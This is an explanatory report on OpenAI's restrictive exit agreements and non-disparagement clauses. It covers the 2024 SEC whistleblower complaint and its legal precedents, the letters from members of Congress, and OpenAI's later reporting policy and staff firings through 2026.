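# Whistleblower complaints and congressional scrutiny of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, 2024 to 2026

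## The exit agreements and the events of May to August 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used to ask departing employees to sign an exit agreement that bound them to secrecy and forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The practice became public on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper (2024) described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox. Six days later, OpenAI released most of its former employees from the ban on criticism. Over the summer, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, whistleblowers took a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, and members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters.

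People still disagree about what was wrong. The whistleblowers' lawyers say the agreements broke an existing SEC rule against impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI says it had already fixed the problem when Congress asked about it. The signers of the open letter worried that a company could follow every rule and still keep its staff quiet, because whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signers fear from AI break no law.

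### Secrecy, equity and tender offers

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in one, that forbids someone to share specified information. Many technology companies use NDAs, and few people object to engineers having to keep source code secret. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. An engineer who has signed only an NDA can tell a newspaper that her former employer is reckless, as long as she reveals no confidential information, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid this.

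Equity is a financial stake in a company. Vox noted in a second report on 22 May 2024 that equity often made up most of an OpenAI employee's expected earnings, as it does at many start-ups. Employees earn it gradually, on a schedule in their contracts, and the part they have earned so far is "vested". People in Silicon Valley tend to think of vested equity like salary already paid, which an employer should not ask an employee to return.

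How freely an employee can sell that stake depends largely on whether the company is public. A Google employee can sell her shares on the stock market whenever she likes, without her employer's permission. OpenAI in 2024 was private, had no stock market listing in prospect, and was too expensive for any likely buyer of the whole firm. Its staff could turn their equity into cash only through a tender offer, a sale organised by the company. One such deal, in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI decided when to hold a tender offer and, under its documents at the time, who could sell. A former employee could therefore own several million dollars' worth of OpenAI on paper and, for years after leaving, be unable to spend any of it without the company's cooperation.

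CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI used this control. By June 2024 OpenAI had held three rounds of sales, the first in mid-2021 and the latest between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically had to wait months longer than current employees to sell. In at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees. Those who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official offer and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

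OpenAI used separate tiers to avoid delaying the sale for current staff. It also pointed out that everyone in the same tender offer must by law receive certain information. In earlier rounds this had included detailed finances and unannounced dealings with Microsoft, which OpenAI understandably did not want to give to people working for rivals. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally keep wide discretion over buying back their equity. It was unusual, however, to use that discretion to obtain a promise of silence.

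### What Vox reported

The exit agreement, which Piper had seen, permanently barred signers from criticizing OpenAI and from acknowledging that the NDA existed. The whistleblowers' lawyers later objected to this kind of secrecy in their letter to the SEC. Employees could lose their vested equity by declining to sign, or by signing and then breaking the terms at any later time.

According to the second report, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, OpenAI's power to make the threat came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled its equity. Under those documents, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose her vested "units" of equity. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims arising from the person's time at the company. But the release that OpenAI gave departing staff also contained the non-disparagement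 provision, as the company acknowledged in its later memo to them. An employee who was willing to give up her right to sue therefore also had to give up her right to criticise the company in order to keep her equity.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then its vice president of people, signed a separation letter telling employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the NDA. In a contract, each side gives something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration. In return for lifelong silence, OpenAI offered only equity that the employee had already earned.

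In practice, people often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

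Most people signed. One who refused and sought legal advice received a second set of papers. OpenAI had first warned that he might lose his units. It now wrote that, unless he signed, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The practical difference is small for someone who can sell only through a tender offer, because he would keep a stake that he could not turn into money. But excluding him from sales would still let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

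Former employees worried about this because the documents gave OpenAI several other ways to deprive them of their equity's value. The company had absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, and it could reduce the vested holdings of anyone it fired to zero. CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time at "fair market value". The clause was in a document relating to Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage the offerings. Employees had filed tax forms putting the fair market value of their units at $0 when they received them, and some asked whether OpenAI could take the units for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell at $0. No one has produced a case in which it did. The complaint was about the threat, which can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

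### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The best-known person to refuse the agreement is Daniel Kokotajlo. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. His exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which he thought was unethical and refused to sign.

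The equity at stake was worth about $2 million according to TIME, and nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

The early coverage is less clear about whether he lost the money. Piper wrote in May 2024 that he had had to surrender it, while VentureBeat reported in June that he had chosen to give it up. But in its memo of 23 May, OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and promised not to, even for people who had never signed. Sayidali and her co-authors write that he gambled the money and that OpenAI backed down after press attention. That seems the most accurate description, since he left expecting to give up about $2 million so that he could criticise OpenAI, and the company then said it would not take the money.

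TIME noted that confidentiality agreements still bound him even though he had refused to sign. He could publicly call OpenAI reckless, which his colleagues who had signed could not, but he could not reveal whatever confidential information had led him to think so.

### Altman's apology and the release memo

In OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson told Piper after her article appeared that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so when people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

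On 18 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed in a post on X that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". He said that OpenAI had never used it and apologised, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Altman's claim that he did not know about the clawback clauses is hard to accept without further explanation. The incorporation documents containing them are dated 10 April 2023, and Altman signed them in three places. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge and received no direct answer. The signatures do not prove that he knew, since chief executives do sign long documents they have not read. They do show that the power to cancel equity was set out in documents the chief executive signed, not just in a form letter from the personnel department. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox,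 Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI's leadership knew of the problem in roughly April 2024, some weeks before Piper's article, but apologised publicly only after the article appeared.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told them that their vested units were safe "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.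 Former employees with mutual clauses remained bound by them, which is why Bloomberg referred to a majority of former employees rather than all of them.

Vox rightly called this a huge step forward from the apology of 18 May, but OpenAI's statement covered only criticism and the cancelling of equity. It did not mention the confidentiality terms or make any promise about tender offers, although OpenAI had threatened exclusion from them when its first threat failed.

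In late May, one former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a share sale or force them to sell. He was still waiting for an answer when CNBC published its account on 11 June. OpenAI's spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. This did not fully address the complaints, which were about who could sell, when, and how much.

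OpenAI conceded most of this later in June. It set the same sales limit for current and former staff, allowed people who had joined competitors to sell, and promised not to enforce any clause forcing a sale at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current employees kept one advantage, the right to sell first if staff offered more shares than investors wanted to buy. When SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought shares from staff that December at $210 each, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the rules.

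### Dates, June to August 2024

By the time the tender rules changed, people outside OpenAI's staff had joined the argument. Footnotes in the last letter below, on the U.S. Senate (2024) website, give the dates of most of the other documents.

- **4 June 2024:** Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish the open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
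- **1 July 2024:** Lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers send the SEC letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler.
- **13 July 2024:** The Washington Post makes the SEC letter public.
- **22 July 2024:** Five senators, Schatz, Luján and colleagues, write to Altman.
- **31 July 2024:** Kwon replies to the five senators for OpenAI.
- **1 August 2024:** Senator Chuck Grassley writes to Altman.
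- **8 August 2024:** Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan write to Altman.

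## The complaint that OpenAI's agreements broke securities law

The whistleblowers' lawyers first filed the SEC complaint, a confidential document with copies of OpenAI's agreements attached. On 1 July 2024 they followed it with the SEC letter, urging Gensler to open an investigation immediately. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source, but the complaint and its attachments are still not public. Kohn said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his firm had filed on behalf of one or more current or former employees. He wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have deterred people from reporting.

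Much of the anger at OpenAI in May had been about the threat to people's equity. The lawyers made a narrower argument, that the contracts could stop someone from taking evidence of a securities violation to the SEC. Federal law forbids such restrictions, regardless of what the employee gets in return.

### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act protects people who report securities violations from retaliation. It also lets them earn a whistleblower award, which the SEC pays when their information leads to a successful enforcement action.

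The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17(a) the following year to stop employers from using contracts to get around the programme. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from speaking directly to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", except for agreements covering some information about lawyers' work for their clients.

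The rule forbids "any action" of this kind, and enforcing a contract is only one example, so a company can also break the rule just by asking an employee to sign one. The SEC has read the phrase broadly. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) described a case in which most of the commissioners thought limiting a whistleblower's access to files was an impediment, even though the whistleblower had already gone to the SEC.

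The SEC first used the rule against a confidentiality agreement in 2015, in a case against KBR, a Houston engineering company. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), the agency knew of no employee whom KBR had prevented from reporting and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the agreement. The SEC still fined KBR $130,000 because the agreement's wording discouraged people from coming forward.

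It is hard to see how else the rule could work, though it may seem harsh, because an employee who reads the clause, believes it and keeps quiet leaves no evidence. If the SEC had to find such an employee before it could act, it would have the most difficulty enforcing the rule against the most effective clauses.

### The four alleged violations

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four features of OpenAI's agreements that the lawyers objected to. For each one, they cited at least one case in which the SEC had penalised another company.

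They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Telling a regulator that a company has deceived its investors is clearly criticism of the company, so an employee who took a lifelong ban literally would never report anything. The lawyers cited the case against the security company Brink's, which the SEC (2022) found had forbidden employees to give outsiders financial or business information without its written approval, with no exception for whistleblowers. Brink's added a $75,000 damages clause in 2015, shortly after the KBR case. It later put whistleblower protections into its executives' severance agreements but kept the old wording for ordinary staff until 2019. It paid a $400,000 penalty.

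The OpenAI and Brink's agreements lacked the same exception, and both companies backed their terms with a threat of financial loss. NYU Law quotes the SEC's finding that Brink's employees had to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and possibly paying $75,000 plus legal fees. The comparison is imperfect, since the SEC's summary of the Brink's case describes a confidentiality agreement and does not mention a ban on criticism.

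The lawyers also alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The closest precedent for this allegation is KBR, a case that Kohn's firm had brought to the SEC. When KBR investigated possible misconduct, it had witnesses sign a statement that they could not discuss the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". Witnesses who discussed it without authorization risked dismissal.

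KBR's statement did not mention the SEC, but an accountant who told an investigator that KBR was inflating its revenue would have needed permission from the company's lawyers before also telling the SEC. The lawyers could have refused, and even if they had agreed, the company would have known that she was about to report it. An OpenAI employee would face the same problem under the alleged consent clause.

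KBR fixed its form with two sentences. They said that nothing in the form prohibited the signer from reporting possible violations of federal law to any government agency, and that the signer did not need the company's permission to report or have to tell it afterwards. Similar wording in OpenAI's agreements would let employees report possible violations to the SEC or another government agency without asking or telling OpenAI, and OpenAI could still forbid them to give its source code to a competitor. The part about not telling OpenAI would be important because Nicodemus, in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, reported a further allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI of their communications with regulators.

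The lawyers' third objection was to secrecy about the agreements themselves. The exit agreement that Vox described barred people from acknowledging that the NDA existed. If a contract is illegal, a clause like this stops the employee from showing it to the SEC as evidence.

The precedent was J.P. Morgan Securities, which the SEC (2024) had fined $18 million that January. Between 2020 and 2023, the firm regularly asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to keep the agreement and the facts about their account secret. At least 362 signed. They could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact the agency on their own initiative. The SEC decided that this exception was too narrow because the rule is meant to encourage people to come forward. A standard exception for official inquiries would therefore probably not have made OpenAI's agreements lawful either. The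 J.P. Morgan signers were clients, not employees, but the rule protects any "individual".

The allegation with the most support in earlier cases is that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2013 BlueLinx, an Atlanta building products distributor, added such a waiver to all its severance agreements. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing their severance pay and other benefits. BlueLinx paid $265,000, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). The SEC objected that BlueLinx had removed "critically important financial incentives" to report, according to the order as quoted by JD Supra. An award could replace some of the income lost by whistleblowers, who may have trouble finding another job in their industry. The lawyers also cited award waiver cases against Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet and Gaia.

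### The remedies and the effect of later reforms

The lawyers asked the SEC to do four things, which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto set out in their press release:

- make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection;
- make it notify all past and current employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC;
- fine it for all the improper agreements;
- direct it to correct the culture of secrecy that its past actions had created.

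The lawyers knew that OpenAI had already started changing its agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quotes them asking for an investigation of OpenAI's "prior NDAs" and a review of its "current efforts" to comply. They argued that fixing the agreements was no defence, because the SEC had fined KBR even though KBR had rewritten its form. KBR had also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact its US employees who had signed the form since August 2011, sending them the SEC's order and telling them that they could go to the authorities without permission.

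A new NDA helps only the people who sign it. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 would still have the old contract and might reasonably think it still bound her. Legal Dive therefore concluded that, even if OpenAI's latest NDAs were lawful, the SEC should make the company contact everyone who had signed the old ones and remedy any harm, such as withheld severance pay.

A later case against the retailer Foot Locker supports the lawyers' argument more strongly than KBR does. Foot Locker's separation agreements expressly allowed employees to take part in SEC investigations but required them to waive whistleblower awards. The company began removing the waiver in March 2024 and finished by June, before the SEC contacted it. The SEC gave it credit for these reforms but still fined it $148,000 in May 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower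 Protections* (2026).

The fine would probably have been the least important of the four remedies. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates that Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each of its 148 agreements. J.P. Morgan paid about $50,000 for each of its 362 known signers. Nobody outside OpenAI and the SEC knows how many agreements are at issue, but at those rates a company with 500 of them would pay between $500,000 and $25 million. Either sum would have been small for OpenAI. Former employees would have benefited more from a letter telling them they were free to talk to the SEC.

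### Private companies and AI safety

The SEC rule begins with "No person", so it can apply to private companies like OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones. Private companies also sell securities. OpenAI raised money from investors and organised tender offers, and lying to the buyers in such a sale can be securities fraud.

The SEC has also applied the rule to a private company. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 for making certain departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. In setting the penalty, it considered that Monolith had told former employees they could still collect awards. According to Ballard Spahr, Monolith had fewer than 250 employees, and the SEC found no evidence that the waiver had discouraged anyone from reporting. An SEC official said at the time that both "private and public companies" had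 to comply. OpenAI would therefore have a hard time arguing that the rule didn't apply to it because it was private or small.

A much bigger limitation is that the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. If an OpenAI employee believed that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, that danger would not in itself be a securities violation. But if OpenAI had falsely told investors that it had tested the model for this danger, the false statement could be one, and the rule would protect the employee's right to report it to the SEC, though not to a newspaper.

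In *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) stressed this limit in the Brink's case. She agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but objected to a settlement term requiring the company to promise employees that they could report to any federal, state or local agency. In her view, the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to impose such a broad requirement. Her colleagues included the term anyway. If she is right, OpenAI's alleged consent clause breaks the rule only because it covers the SEC, and OpenAI could comply with a narrower exception than KBR's.

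The firm also pointed to laws other than securities law. Its fact sheet cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Kohn also raised possible obstruction of justice. The obstruction law the lawyers cited in the SEC letter punishes people who retaliate against someone for giving truthful information to law enforcement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI retaliated this way, so the charge looks much weaker than the one under Rule 21F-17(a).

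The lawyers relied heavily on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, to explain why the SEC should care about AI in particular. The order directed federal agencies to use existing laws to protect people from the harms of AI, and the lawyers wrote that it required the SEC to enforce the rule in the AI industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This removed an argument for urgency but barely weakened the lawyers' legal case, because the SEC's power to enforce the rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule was still in force in June 2026.

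Securities law may soon cover more of what OpenAI tells people about its risks. In July 2026, when the company was planning a stock market listing, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, described its letter to the SEC in Fortune (2026). The coalition wanted the agency to make sure OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks to investors. A listed company has to publish regular reports on its business and risks. The more OpenAI has to tell investors about safety, the more often employees will know of false statements they can report to the SEC.

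### Untested precedents and the SEC's silence

The lawyers overstated SEC precedent when they wrote that it "requires" an enforcement action. The agency can choose which cases to bring, and the earlier cases are settlements in which companies accepted penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The KBR order and the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) both contain a note that the findings do not bind anyone else. Regulatory Oversight points out that every company accused under the whistleblower rule has settled, so no court has decided whether wording like this impedes whistleblowers. OpenAI could have been the first to contest such an accusation, but that would have been risky because the SEC has interpreted the rule in much the same way since 2015, under several chairs.

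The larger uncertainty is what OpenAI's contracts actually contained. Even reports of the same letter differ. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes agreements that prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about securities violations, while Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) describes a requirement to get consent first. A contract might also have banned disclosure generally, with no exception for regulators, which the lawyers could fairly have described either way. If the agreements contained the four terms as alleged, which only someone with the exhibits can check, the case against OpenAI is strong, and strongest on the award waiver.

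An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency "does not comment on the existence or nonexistence" of possible whistleblower submissions (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

There is no public sign that the SEC has taken action against OpenAI. Debevoise called the Foot Locker case the first settlement of its kind since January 2025, which rules out a settlement with OpenAI between that date and the Foot Locker case. The reviews of the Foot Locker case by Regulatory Oversight and Ervine, in *SEC Enforcement* (2026), also do not mention any action against OpenAI. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked at the agreements and dropped the matter, may still be investigating, or may never have started.

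Gensler, who received the letter, has since left the SEC. Lawyers disagree about how much his successor as chair, Paul Atkins, cares about the rule. Regulatory Oversight cites the Foot Locker case as evidence of "clear continuity" with Gensler's many cases. Debevoise, quoted by Ervine, thinks the SEC may now be less active but will still pursue clear violations. That view fits the record better, since the SEC went about 16 months without a settlement under the rule.

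## OpenAI's answer and the questions from Congress

OpenAI tells its critics that it had already fixed its agreements by the time anyone in Congress asked about them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, made this case most fully in a letter to five senators on 31 July 2024. Two more letters from Congress followed within eight days, with harder questions, and OpenAI has publicly answered few of those questions.

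### The reforms OpenAI pointed to

NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon pledged OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan quoted more of his reply in a letter on the U.S. Senate website. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had told staff about the change in May, contacted them again in July and updated the relevant documents. He added that the employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", and that since March 2024 staff had been able to use an "Integrity Line" to anonymously report concerns about AI safety or violations of law and company policy.

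OpenAI's record here is respectable. It dropped most of its bans on criticism within a week of Vox's report, two months before the first letter from Congress. It had set up the hotline before the scandal, though OpenAI (2026) later gave the date as April, not March. The handbook also goes further than Rule 21F-17(a), since it would let an employee warn any government agency that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

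Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, wrote that the company deserved credit for the change on non-disparagement, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. But he added that staff might still fear "other forms of retaliation for disclosure", such as dismissal or a lawsuit.

In public, OpenAI was less careful about the exception for mutual agreements. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees", according to Press Herald (2024). Altman also left out the exception. OpenAI has not said how many people still have mutual clauses. There are probably few, but people who negotiate their own exit terms tend to be senior, so some of them may know a lot.

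### What the three letters asked

The five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote first. They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other provision that could penalise people for raising concerns publicly, such as its power to keep employees out of tender offers (U.S. Senate, 2024). Because OpenAI requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report, the senators asked whether it did the same, and whom its own channels reported to. They also asked about computing power for safety research, cybersecurity, outside testing and the monitoring of released models.

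Kwon directly answered the question about non-disparagement but not the one about tender offers, where he wrote only that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The omission is odd, because the company had loosened its tender rules in June and could have told the senators about it.

Senator Chuck Grassley was more interested in the contracts themselves. His office had given the SEC letter to Reuters in July, and his staff had asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) put three requests in writing, with a deadline two weeks later:

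- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements and, if so, copies of the new versions;
- how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, with records showing whether OpenAI had let them;
- how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and how each had ended.

The second request was a good way to test the allegation that employees needed OpenAI's consent. If even a few people had asked for permission, they must have thought they needed it. A lack of requests would prove much less, because an employee who is afraid to report the company is unlikely to ask it for permission.

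Bourgeois responded to Grassley's letter by repeating that OpenAI's policy protected reports to government agencies. Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, told The Washington Post that the company had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested.

Warren and Trahan wrote a week later, after reading Kwon's reply. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked "which document governs" when the handbook and an employee's agreements conflict. They requested every version of the handbook since January 2022, the messages to staff from May and July 2024, and the updated documents. The rest of their letter covered safety reviews before product releases and Altman's financial conflicts of interest.

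Warren and Trahan's letter misattributes a quotation. It says the signers of the open letter had announced that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but the open letter does not contain those words. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote them to his team when he resigned in April 2024, according to the New York Times article that Warren and Trahan cite, as republished by the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo also signed the open letter, which may explain the mistake. Warren and Trahan therefore attributed his reason for resigning to all thirteen signers, two of whom came from Google DeepMind.

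OpenAI does not seem to have published a written reply to Grassley, and it is unclear whether it replied to Warren and Trahan. It may have answered either letter privately.

| Question | OpenAI's public answer | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Will it enforce non-disparagement clauses? (Schatz and colleagues) | No, unless they are mutual | No agreements known to be public |
| Will it give up the power to keep critics out of tender offers? (Schatz and colleagues) | Only that it will not cancel vested equity | None known |
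| How can staff raise concerns? (Schatz and colleagues) | Through internal channels, the Integrity Line or government agencies | Reporting policy, published October 2024 and January 2026 |
| What do the revised agreements say? (Grassley) | That it has updated them | None by early August 2024, according to Grassley's office |
| How many employees asked to disclose information to federal authorities? (Grassley) | None known | None known |
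| How many reports has the hotline received? (Warren and Trahan) | None known | None known |
| Does the handbook or the contract govern? (Warren and Trahan) | None known | None known |

### What a letter from Congress can compel

OpenAI could have ignored all three letters without breaking the law. Grassley signed his as ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Budget Committee. Senate committees can issue subpoenas, legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents, but a ranking member cannot issue one alone. The Budget Committee was also unlikely to issue one, since it mainly works on federal spending and revenue. The signers of the other letters did not claim to be writing for a committee.

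Members of Congress can embarrass a company that doesn't answer, as Slattery did when she told a newspaper that the documents had not arrived. They can also use a company's answers, or its silence, to argue for new laws. Grassley took over the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025, which put him in a much stronger position, and he introduced a bill on AI whistleblowers that May.

### The clauses OpenAI has not discussed

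In the same response to Grassley, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions and since "updated our documents accordingly". But only one of the four violations that the whistleblowers' lawyers alleged was about non-disparagement. The others were about needing consent to go to the authorities, keeping the agreements secret, and giving up whistleblower awards.

If a contract contained all four terms and OpenAI deleted only the ban on criticism, a former employee could tell a newspaper that the company was reckless. But she would still need OpenAI's consent to give the SEC confidential evidence that the company had lied to investors. She also could not show the agency her contract, and she would get no award if the case succeeded.

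The handbook would help with the consent requirement only if it overrides the contract, which is why Warren and Trahan's question was useful. Employers can usually rewrite a handbook whenever they like. Employees sign their contracts, though, and many contracts state that they replace any other understanding between the two sides. If the handbook and the contract conflicted, a cautious employee would probably obey the contract.

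OpenAI may well have fixed all of this in July 2024. The SEC letter was public by then, and KBR had needed only two sentences to fix its own form. If OpenAI did revise its agreement, it could settle most of the argument about its current contracts by publishing the new version with the names removed. It has published its reporting policy twice but does not seem to have published the agreement.

### The reporting policy

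The policy is still the best public evidence of what OpenAI now permits. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies or giving them documents. OpenAI did not say whether an employee had to tell the company first.

The current version, dated 12 January 2026, is clearer. In it, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. It also promises to protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. Outside authorities include Congress, regulators and the police. This wording is close to KBR's revised wording and contradicts nearly every part of the alleged consent requirement.

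The policy is less helpful to people who signed the old exit agreements. It applies to employees, interns, agents and others providing services to OpenAI, and protects former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires this. OpenAI said in its announcement that former employees' confidentiality agreements are subject to the right to make protected disclosures, which gives those outside the European Union some reassurance. But they would need to know which disclosures the law protects. Neither the announcement nor the main text of the policy mentions whistleblower awards or secrecy about the agreements.

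The newer version also drops the explicit permission to give documents to agencies. It lists taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law". A whistleblower with a good lawyer would probably be fine, but one without a lawyer might not take the evidence.

OpenAI handles internal reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days, and a credible allegation leads to an investigation. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks a launch is dangerous can therefore make sure her bosses know,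 but she has no right to have the decision reconsidered.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people raising concerns at AI companies, had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that it significantly or partly addresses 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. The policy still has serious gaps. Its ban on retaliation may not be legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires, and it has no appeals process. It also doesn't provide for reporting how often people use the system or with what results, so employees still lack the figures that Warren and Trahan asked for in 2024.

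A company can also withdraw a voluntary policy. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

### Whether staff speak freely

Former employees now criticise OpenAI openly, and some have a lot of money at stake. In April 2025, twelve of them joined a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. Under the old exit agreement, a signer who joined such a filing would have risked losing their equity. This is good evidence that the reforms of May 2024 worked for former employees, at least on public criticism.

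The evidence about current employees is less clear. In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The Currency reported that OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, as Landymore also reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

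No public evidence shows which account is right. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but executives who object to a product can also commit misconduct, and an employer that had found misconduct would have to act on it regardless of those objections. The case has little to do with non-disclosure agreements, since Beiermeister was able to deny the accusation in the press. It is most likely to affect her former colleagues, who saw an executive oppose a product and then lose her job. An anonymous hotline does little for employees whose jobs require them to object openly.

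About nine months later, around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dismissal is more relevant because it concerned the handling of information. OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

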